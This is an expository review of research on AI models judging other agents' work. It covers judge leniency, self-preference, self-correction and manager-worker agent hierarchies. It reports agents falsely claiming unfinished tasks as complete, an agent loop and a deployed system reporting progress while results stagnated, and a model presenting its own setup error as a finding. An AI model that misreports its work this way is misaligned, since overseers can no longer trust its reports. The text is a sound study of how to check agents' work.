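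Whether two models come from the same company is a poor predictor of how often they make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, errors were most correlated between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both made by OpenAI. The correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout was only 0.16.

Accuracy also matters as much as independence. Gorbett and colleagues show that if two models accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

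pq + r√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

The first term depends only on the error rates and made up about half of the total in their data. They trained simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share did not fall at all. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would gain more by testing particular pairs than by just switching to another developer's model.

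Part of this testing works without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite separately. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers caught 30 to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in the four datasets that allowed such pairs. A company could ask its worker and manager models whether the supplier had confirmed the delivery, and separately whether the confirmation was still outstanding. But if both models consistently misread an expected date as a confirmation, they will answer yes and then no, and the test will miss the error.

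## Measurements of AI models as judges of other agents' work

A manager agent usually decides whether to accept a worker's task by reading the report, and perhaps the log, rather than redoing the task. Researchers can measure how well models do this by having them judge work that people have already marked as sound or faulty.

These measurements concern two biases. Leniency bias is a judge's tendency to accept faulty work more often than it rejects sound work, whoever produced it. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own or its model family's output higher than the quality warrants. A manager that approves 40% of the faulty reports from every worker is lenient but has no self-preference. If it approves 40% of the faulty reports from its own model and only 10% of those from other models, it has self-preference. A company can avoid self-preference by running the manager on a different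 model from the workers, but this reduces leniency only if the new model is stricter.

### Leniency toward failed runs

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest test of leniency. It had 27 models judge 1,019 runs in which agents attempted tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. The agents ran on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models, and some runs took 100 steps. Three people read the full record of each run, and two senior reviewers together settled any disagreements. The final human verdicts were that 440 runs had succeeded and 579 had failed. A right answer counted as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified it through the computer, and the models' instructions included the same rule.

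Each judge received the agent's written reasoning, its actions, and the last five screenshots. The judges had no tools, so they could not open the edited file or reload the page.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, with 89.7% of its verdicts correct. It accepted 91% of the successful runs and caught 89% of the failed ones. GPT-4o, a much older model, accepted 97% of the successful runs but caught only 69% of the failures, and the small open model Qwen3-VL-30B caught fewer than half. A few judges were too strict, such as GPT-5.2, which caught 92% of the failures but rejected 27% of the successful runs.

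Across all judges, false approvals outnumbered false rejections by about three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as complete, which accounted for two thirds of all errors. False approvals were more common partly because more runs failed than succeeded. Opus 4.8 erred at similar rates on both, wrongly approving 11% of failed runs and rejecting 9% of successful ones. If these rates held for a company checking 1,000 reports, of which 100 were faulty, Opus 4.8 would make about 11 false approvals and 80 false rejections.

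The judges were much more lenient on a harder subset of 284 runs. Sun and colleagues took most of these from runs on which their own annotators had disagreed, and 70% of the 284 were failures. Opus 4.8 was again the best judge, but its accuracy of 69.7% was no better than rejecting every run. The judges' average accuracy was 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 46% of the failures, compared with 80% in the full set, while GPT-4o caught 17% and Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5%. In many of these runs, the agent ended by saying it had finished.

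These figures understate how accurately the models judge everyday work, because the researchers chose the runs for their difficulty. They also do not show that people would do better. The correct verdicts came from people who could discuss a difficult run at length, and a single annotator reading it alone was often wrong too.

Judges were even less reliable at grading how well a successful run had fulfilled its instruction. Most gave nearly every run the top rating, much as Army raters do in their appraisals.

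### What the verdicts depend on

Sun and colleagues tested what the judges relied on by changing one part of the input at a time and measuring the effect on accuracy and how many verdicts flipped.

| Change to the judge's input | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different choice of screenshots | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No written reasoning, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
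| No written reasoning or actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Same input, judged again with random sampling | little change | 6–9% |

Changing the screenshots changed no more verdicts than asking the same judge twice. Using anywhere from one to sixteen screenshots changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend. Removing the text had a far larger effect, especially on websites, where the text showed what the agent had typed.

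Sun and colleagues conclude that the judges rely on the agent's own account, and that this is why a confident closing claim fools them. The first claim is well supported, although every test left at least one screenshot in place, so the final image may still matter a great deal. The second is an inference. Judges became less accurate without the text, so the agent's account is their best source of information even though it sometimes misleads them. The list of actions was more useful than the reasoning, and it is harder to get wrong because the system records each action when the agent takes it. A manager might therefore be harder to fool if it read a worker's actions before its conclusions, but the study did not test this.

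The judges also caught faulty plans, which are visible in the text, more often than failures that depended on reading the screen correctly. In the supplier example, a manager would be more likely to notice that a worker never planned to contact the supplier than that the worker had misread the order page.

Letting the judges reason for longer helped the weakest one by a few points and barely helped the best ones. A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge and cost several times as much.

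The top judges agreed with each other at about 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of this agreement comes from both judges being right, since two judges that are each right 89.5% of the time would reach about 0.62 even if their errors were independent. At 0.71, both would be wrong on about 3.3% of runs, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent, which gives an error correlation of about 0.24.

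On 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, and Sun and colleagues suggest that a better way of combining verdicts could exploit this. The figure is less promising than it sounds, because a pool with one judge that approves everything and another that rejects everything would always contain a correct verdict, and this pool included judges that approved almost everything.

Agreement among judges was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Sun and colleagues collected a separate set of runs, kept the roughly 85% on which strong judges were nearly unanimous, and trained two small models on those verdicts. In the main test, the larger model accepted 85% of the successful runs and caught 86% of the failures, which shows that a judge can cost a small fraction as much as the best ones without being lenient. A company could similarly act on unanimous verdicts and send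 the remaining reports to a person, although unanimous judges would still sometimes be wrong.

### Judges that miss invalid feedback

AI judges can be far more lenient when faults are rare and the judge has to understand someone else's reasoning. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote feedback to help the students, then judged each other's feedback. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because the suggestion was wrong or referred to code that did not exist.

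Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge.

High overall accuracy can hide a judge's failure to catch invalid feedback. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback. Out of 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, it would reject about 19 of the invalid items and 37 of the valid ones. It would be right 91% of the time, but a judge that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. About two-thirds of its rejections would be mistaken, so a worker that obeyed them all would often change something that was correct.

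Most judges are right less than half of the time on invalid feedback, so the Condorcet jury theorem predicts that a majority vote will not help. A majority of the fourteen judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the fourteen judges reject it. The veto caught more of the invalid items, though still only 30.9%, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Choosing the threshold of four required human labels to test it against.

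Their other remedy, calibration, corrects the overall count instead of the individual verdicts. If a share g of a model's output is valid, and a judge accepts a share a of valid and catches a share d of invalid output, then the share it approves is

ga + (1 − g)(1 − d)

With human labels for a few models, one can estimate a and d and then calculate g for a new model. Suppose the judge with a = 0.96 and d = 0.25 approves 94% of a new model's feedback. Then g is 90%, so about one item in ten is invalid.

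With a judge this lenient, small errors can change the estimate a lot. If the judge had approved 93% instead of 94%, the estimate would have fallen to 86%. Jain and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting the formula to all fourteen judges and all fourteen models at once. Using human labels for five models, they estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for the minority veto and up to 17.6 for a single judge. A company could use calibration to estimate that 10% of its approved reports are faulty, but not to identify the faulty reports.

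GPT-4o caught 69% of the failed computer runs, but most of the judges in Jain and colleagues' study, including GPT-4o's contemporaries, caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. Sun and colleagues' best judges are newer models, which may explain some of the difference. But GPT-4o's own rate fell to 17% on the hard runs, which suggests that the task matters as much as the model. A company therefore has to measure an AI manager's detection rate on its own kind of work rather than rely on published figures.

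### When a judge prefers its own output

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models could recognize their own text and scored it higher, relative to other texts, than human annotators did. Training models to be better or worse at recognizing their own text raised or lowered this self-preference, which suggested that recognition caused it.

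But a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If a strong model's answers are better than a weak model's 90% of the time, an unbiased judge should choose them 90% of the time, even if the judge is the strong model. Later studies therefore looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse and counted how often the judge still chose it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a further problem with this method. A judge that answered a question wrongly probably finds that question hard, so it may also be unable to tell which answer is better. It would then choose its own wrong answer about half the time even without bias. To control for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the judge's extra votes for its own answer, compared with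 the replacement, as self-preference.

They applied this control to the setups of four earlier studies, using 37,448 comparisons and 16 models, mostly from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. On average, the control explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than inferior ones by other models. However, there were only 163 such cases, and GPT-5 rather than a person had decided which summaries were inferior.

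Some models show larger effects than the average. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of the vote against a better answer, and other models' wrong answers about 43%. The 19-point difference is self-preference. But the 43% is also a problem for anyone who uses the model as a manager, because it means the model often rates a wrong answer above a better one, whoever wrote it. Most of what the earlier studies called self-preference is thus ordinary bad judging, which hiding the author's identity would not fix.

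The judges in that study were old by 2026. In August, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. The models did not write anything, so that they could not recognize their own writing style. Instead, each model chose 20 of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as events or characters, and did this 30 times. All ten models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one.

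Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average, GPT-5.5 by 0.86 points and Kimi K2.6 by 1.09. But other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues found a difference of only 0.003 points after they adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

In a second experiment, the judges saw each selection labeled as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and the label was false half of the time. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, and its real origin made no difference. All ten judges scored work higher when it was labeled as their own. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work with that label and left its other scores unchanged. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's, and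 six judges did both.

Choosing story ingredients is very different from office work, so Chae and colleagues repeated the labeling experiment with research proposals. The "own" label had a small effect that did not always favor the supposed author. It raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1.

Designers of agent hierarchies have some control over how work is labeled by author. A manager may be slightly stricter with a report labeled "from another agent" than with a draft it believes it wrote itself. An agent that checks its own work may therefore be more lenient by default. It is not clear whether a manager treats work from a subagent that runs on the same model as its own or as another agent's, but a system can leave out the author's identity.

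Removing the label that shows who wrote an answer may not prevent self-preference if the judge recognizes its own style. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 20 models compared their own written answers with other models' answers of about equal quality. More capable models did not show less self-preference and often showed more. Asking the judges to compare the answers on separate criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had decided which answers were equally good, so any preferences they share with a judge would distort the comparison.

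In a mixed team of people and agents, self-preference could lead a manager agent to reject an employee's better draft. Recent tests suggest that the employee's draft would often be better. The research group Epoch AI graded models by the criteria it applies to its own employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

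In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported results for six models in November. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

If a manager agent did choose its own work over a better human version, the cause might be self-preference or poor judgment of the task. A model that mistakes a faulty setup for a discovery when doing the work will probably make the same mistake when judging it, so it may not recognize why the human version is better. Roytburg and colleagues' control could separate the two explanations. If the model chooses another model's flawed output over the better human work as often as it chooses its own, then it is a poor judge of the task or favors AI-written work in general, and its own authorship is not the cause.

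### What one approval is worth

The measured rates make it possible to calculate how much an approval should change anyone's confidence in a report. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that the report is sound by

(share of sound reports approved) / (share of faulty reports approved)

Suppose 20% of a worker's reports are faulty, so the odds that a report is sound are 4 to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 approved 91.1% of successful runs and 11.1% of failed ones, so its approval multiplies those odds by 8.2, to about 33 to 1. This means 3% of the approved reports are faulty. The table repeats the calculation with other rates from Sun and colleagues, and its last row uses the rates that Jain and colleagues found typical.

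| Judge and type of work | Sound work approved | Faulty work approved | Factor | Faulty share after approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, all computer runs | 73.0% | 7.8% | 9.4 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all computer runs | 91.1% | 11.1% | 8.2 | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o, all computer runs | 96.8% | 31.0% | 3.1 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, hard runs | 69.8% | 30.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o, hard runs | 90.7% | 82.8% | 1.1 | 18.6% |
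| Typical judge, feedback on student programs | 96% | 75% | 1.3 | 16.3% |

An approval from Opus 4.8 is therefore useful evidence across the full set of runs, while GPT-4o's approval of a hard run provides almost none. A manager cannot judge the supplier confirmation from the report alone, so the factor there is exactly 1 and an approval does not change the odds.

The strictest judge, GPT-5.2, gives the most reliable approvals, but it also rejects many sound reports. In a set of 1,000 reports, 200 of them faulty, GPT-5.2 would catch about 7 more faulty reports than Opus 4.8 and wrongly reject about 145 more sound ones.

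An approval is also less reliable when more of the submitted reports are faulty. If half of them are, 11% of those that Opus 4.8 approves are still faulty. A manager that accepts 91% of sound reports would have to catch more than 96% of faulty ones to reduce the share of faulty reports from 20% before review to 1% after a single approval. No judge in Sun and colleagues' test came close to that combination.

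A second manager can make up some of the difference. If two managers had Opus 4.8's rates and made independent errors, the second approval would multiply the odds that a report is sound by another 8.2 and reduce the share of approved reports that are faulty from 3% to 0.4%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.24, the level implied by the agreement among the top judges, the second approval would multiply the odds by only 2.9, and 1% of the reports that passed both managers would be faulty. If the second manager approved everything the first had approved, the share would stay at 3%.

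## Experiments on self-correction with and without outside evidence

Experiments in which a model checks its own answer help show what checking can add, because researchers control what the model learns before it revises. In intrinsic self-correction, the model rereads its answer with no new information and revises it if it finds a mistake. In grounded self-correction, it first gets outside evidence, such as a test result, a search result or a measurement. For example, a worker agent that has written "the supplier confirmed delivery" could attempt intrinsic self-correction by rereading the sentence, or grounded self-correction by searching the company mailbox.

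### The early failures

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term intrinsic self-correction, though earlier studies had asked models to correct themselves. In its experiments, four models answered questions, reviewed their answers and then answered again. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also did worse.

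Earlier studies reported large gains on the same tests, but they used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. A model that learns its multiple-choice answer is wrong can pick another, and stopping the review at a right answer prevents the model from changing it.

Without the key, the result depends on two rates. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly, then repairs a share w of its wrong answers and spoils a share c of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

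(1 − a)w − ac

GPT-4 started with 95.5% of its answers correct, so changing 4.7% of those to wrong answers would have cancelled out the gain from correcting every wrong one. Similarly, if a manager's workers are mostly right and follow its objections, mistaken objections to a small share of their correct work could cancel out the gain from correcting all their errors.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* Many of the reported successes had used outside information, such as answer keys, web searches or the results of running code. Others had started from poor instructions, which made the first answers worse than necessary. The researchers found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks when merely asked to. Models could do so on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those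 with answers they could check part by part. Large-scale training for self-correction also worked. The researchers concluded that models have more trouble finding mistakes than fixing them.

### What newer models do better

Models sometimes miss a mistake only because it is in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, the model corrected it, but if its own reply contained the same statement, it often ended the reply without correcting it. The gap is the relative drop in the correction rate, so a model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies would have a gap of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The gap averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

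The gap was small or negative in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, which for ordinary models contains few examples of someone making a mistake and then correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89% of the gap without further training.

But these were planted errors, which the models could often recognize as wrong. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When these were presented as someone else's text, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. Sending a worker's report to a second copy of the same model may therefore remove the model's blind spot for its own text but still leave most of the mistakes.

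Reasoning models also seldom correct their own natural mistakes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested eight such models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on math problems. The models often kept reasoning after they had reached an answer, but more than 90% of these reflections confirmed the answer, and mostly under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Many of the confirmed answers were right and needed no correction. Still, the reflections took up 17 to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

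Intrinsic correction has clearly helped on tasks that state the conditions a right answer must meet. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Reviewing its own answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 61% to 83%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

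The gains on expert-level multiple-choice questions were only one to seven points, and some of them may not be corrections. Haiku 4.5 improved from 11% to 13.5%, but after the review it kept the right answer on only 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly. This looks more like guessing again than correcting errors, and guessing again can raise the score of a model that starts out wrong about 90% of the time.

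Training can also make a model a better critic of its own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed that their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws in them. They then made about a quarter of its reward depend on how accurately it graded itself. After this training, its proofs improved over up to seven rounds of revision, and its own grades identified the better ones. The model received no outside evidence while revising, but its training had used some, because mathematicians had graded the proofs that the first verifier learned from.

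Rereading no longer usually makes answers worse, and it helps a lot when the task includes criteria for a right answer. A manager often has to judge work without such criteria.

### One agent and three evaluators

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this situation directly. An agent had to edit a website to increase signups. A simulator calculated signups from four properties of the site: a clear call to action, page size, number of steps and text length. The agent had no access to the simulator. In each cycle, it made a change and explained it, and an evaluator accepted or rejected the change. The system undid rejected changes.

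Park and Choi used the same agent throughout with three kinds of evaluator. The first accepted the agent's own claim of improvement. The second was a stronger model that read its own earlier verdicts, the complete files, the latest changes and the agent's summary, but never saw the number of signups. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative edits that make a page heavier. The third accepted a change only if signups had risen. Park and Choi used each evaluator in three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles.

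The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but in 56% of them signups stayed the same or fell. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Evaluator | Useless or harmful changes accepted | Improvements accepted | Average signups at the peak | Average signups at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own claim | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95 | 77 |
| Model reading the files | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100 | 87 |
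| Signup count | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113 | 113 |

The third row is perfect by definition, since signup counts were used both to make the decisions and to determine which were right. In the second row, 44% of the changes that the strong judge accepted reduced signups, and the judge rejected 38% of the real improvements. Its approval raised the odds that a change was an improvement from 8:10 to 5:4, a factor of about 1.6.

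The judge had sensible reasons for its mistakes. It accepted a redesigned banner with a list of benefits because the page looked cleaner, but signups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites because their links might be broken, although they would have added 15 and 16 signups. It could measure page size and text length from the files, but the files didn't show how visitors would respond.

Errors can build up when an agent has no independent evaluator. In one such run, the agent first removed steps and added a clear headline and button, which raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added testimonials and a form that were supposed to help, but signups fell to 91, even though the agent reported six improvements in a row.

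Park and Choi then set a task that anyone could check by reading the page. The site had to meet five requirements, such as having exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge now made no mistakes, and the gap between it and the outside check disappeared. The agent's own claims were still unreliable, because half of the changes it called improvements achieved nothing. However, the second task was also much easier, and the comparison does not cover flaws that are visible in the text but hard to find, such as an error in a long proof.

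Park and Choi, two independent researchers, ran the experiment as a pilot with one agent model, one judge model (neither named) and three runs per evaluator. The judge's error rates come from only 18 cycles. The researchers had not finalized their plan before they started. Their draft counted a cycle as false progress only if signups did not change. All three evaluators would have scored zero under that definition, because every bad change they accepted did harm. Including harmful changes is reasonable, but it was an amendment to the plan. The size of the gap also depends on the simulator's four properties and their weights.

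The signup count was also an imperfect standard. In one cycle, the agent removed an email verification step and signups rose by 7, but the judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified users. A company might well agree with the judge. An outside measurement protects only against the errors it measures, and real figures also arrive late and vary by chance.

Park and Choi began the work after seeing the problem in practice. For about six weeks, a consumer website had used an agent system that judged its own progress and counted a new way of analyzing the situation as success. The system ran for 61 cycles and accepted all 57 that it evaluated, while visits, signups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. The agents' output described the stagnation, but the system counted that description as another new analysis. After an outside check began to require real results,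 the system moved from analysis to releasing changes in the next cycles. This is one anonymous case, and the company changed both the goal and the evaluator, so it is unclear which change mattered.

### What this means for a manager that reads reports

A manager agent that sees only its workers' reports has even less information than the judge in this experiment, which had all the files. If a worker does not know whether customers like a new page, even a stricter or more capable manager could not tell from the worker's report, as the information limit on agents that exchange only text implies. The manager needs its own access to the sales database and has to check it instead of asking the worker.

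Human managers face the same limit. Park and Choi cite research on website experiments in which, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas experts found plausible had no effect or did harm. Companies run such experiments because experienced people cannot reliably predict the outcome from a description either. Replacing a manager agent with a person who reads the same report would probably help little on such questions.

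Outside evidence can help even when it is very brief. In three further runs, Park and Choi told the agent only whether a change had been accepted or rejected based on the signup count. The site ended with an average of 110 signups, compared with 113 when the agent also saw the signup figures. Most of the benefit seems to come from stopping bad changes rather than from explaining them to the agent.

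Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, reached a similar result with mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They took problems a model had already failed to solve and gave it four new attempts under each of several conditions.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Qwen3.6-27B, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved of 137 |
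| --- | --- | --- |
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Its own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |
| The error message alone | 41 | 30 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

For Qwen, the error message offset nearly all the harm of seeing the failed proof, mostly by identifying obsolete notation. It did not help DeepSeek-Prover, which copied its failed proof in 61% of attempts when it saw the proof without the error message. Neither model did better with feedback than with a fresh start. Every condition needed the proof checker to determine which proofs counted, but the models gained little from its explanations. A manager with a reliable test might therefore do better to discard a failed attempt and start a new worker than to return the work with comments.

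### When a fresh reader still helps

Some faults are visible in the work itself, so a reader can find them without new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives reasons this can work even if the reader runs on the same model as the worker. The reader can concentrate on one claim instead of the whole task. If several workers did the task separately, the reader can also see where their answers differ, which none of the workers could.

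Seeing the worker's reasoning can also affect a checker's judgment. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that a visible chain of reasoning misled judges in much the same way whether or not they had written it. This fits the finding that judges of computer tasks rely on the agent's own account. According to *QED* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving system, a model that writes and checks a proof in the same session tends to accept its own flawed arguments. In an early version of the system, the model checked its proofs in a separate call without seeing its earlier reasoning, but it still often missed subtle flaws.

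The best direct test of reviewing in a new session is inconclusive. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A reviewer in a new session found 27% of the errors, compared with 23% for a second review in the old session and 28% for a single review in the old session. But Song excluded one of the three single-review runs because its records might not be genuine model output, and with that run included, the new session would have found a larger share than the single review. Either way, every kind of review missed more than 70% of the errors.

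A different model may be a better reviewer than the model that wrote the solution. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad problems and revise any solution that a reviewer rejected. It got 52 right without review, 64 with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, and 58 when it reviewed its own solutions. The gain from self-review could be due to chance.

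Gemini caught 85% of its own wrong answers and gpt-oss-20b caught 56%, but Gemini also rejected 35% of its right answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 2%. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, changed no final answers as a reviewer. This was also a pilot, and the difference between 64 and 58 is not statistically significant. Tanveer did not test whether a second independent attempt would have helped as much as a review.

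Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that a separate verification step let Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, recognize flaws it had overlooked while writing. Aletheia scored 95% on a set of olympiad-level proofs without internet access. On doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, but more than 82% of those answers were right. It therefore often admitted failure, which the worker agents in earlier tests seldom did.

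Research problems also require references to published work, and without web search the model sometimes invented papers. After it was trained to use search, it rarely did so. But it still cited real papers for results they do not contain, an error that a verifier can catch only by opening the paper.

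## Controlled comparisons of flat and hierarchical agent teams

A manager that is good at finding faults can still make a team perform worse, for example by sending back sound work or using up resources the workers need. Researchers measure the overall effect by giving the same tasks to teams with and without a manager.

### Five kinds of team on six sets of tasks

The largest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (This is a different Kim from the one who measured correlated errors in résumé ratings.) The researchers ran 260 combinations of a model, a set of tasks and one of five arrangements:

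- a single agent
- independent agents, three of which work separately while the system joins their outputs without comparing them
- a flat team of three agents that debate for three rounds and settle on an answer
- a hierarchy in which a coordinator directs three workers for up to five rounds and combines their findings
- a hybrid with a coordinator and some direct contact between workers.

The models came from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools, task prompts and total reasoning budget, so the members of a team had to split the budget that a single agent could use alone. The table shows the average share of tasks completed.

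| Tasks | Single agent | Flat team | Hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 32.2% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

The hierarchy did better than the flat team on two of the six task sets and worse on four, by five points at most. The results for software bugs and command-line tasks come from only 20 tasks per model, so gaps this small could be due to chance. Over all tasks, the hierarchy completed 46.3%, the flat team 47.7% and the single agent 46.6%.

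The choice of task mattered far more. In financial analysis, the hierarchy did 80.8% better than a single agent, the largest gain in the study. The largest loss was 70.0%, for independent agents on Minecraft planning. Financial questions suit a team because one worker can read company filings while others look at regulation and operations. But independent agents, whose work nobody reviewed, also did 57% better than a single agent on these questions. That accounts for about 20 of the 28 points the hierarchy gained over a single agent, so most of the gain came from searching in parallel rather than from the coordinator.

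In Minecraft, an agent can make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. The hierarchy assigned one worker to the recipe and another to the inventory, although every agent could see both at once. Only the third worker did anything necessary, and messages between the workers used up the budget.

### What the error amplification factor measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, flat teams by 7.8 and hierarchies by 4.4. Banu cites two of these figures. The single agent already failed on 53% of tasks, so the first figure cannot mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often.

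The paper in fact defines two factors. The task-level factor is the one most readers would expect:

(share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks a single agent fails)

The paper puts this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates give 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for the hierarchy. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which are estimates from the agents' logs of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The paper gives no formula for them. A team that wastes a lot of effort but recovers in time could have a high trace-level factor and still give the right answer.

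The trace-level factor was a poor predictor of success. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that held other measures constant, including efficiency and coordination overhead, and found that the factor had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.66). It had a significant effect only in combination with the single agent's success rate.

Kim and colleagues conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between teams better than the spread of errors does, but neither efficiency nor overhead had a significant effect of its own either. More fundamentally, the researchers used one value of the factor for each arrangement, whatever the model or task. The 260 results therefore contain only five different values, and each arrangement also has its own fixed overhead, efficiency and number of messages. This gives the regression little basis for separating the effect of spreading errors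 from that of anything else that sets independent agents apart. Its result is therefore only weak evidence against the value of a manager's checks, and the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 is also weak evidence in their favor.

The logs contain more direct signs of checking. Agents working alone lost track of earlier information at rates of 15.8 to 25.2%, compared with 11.2% in flat teams and 8.3% in hierarchies. Contradictions were also rarest in hierarchies. The coordinator seems to have prevented some slips, but this did not lead to more completed tasks.

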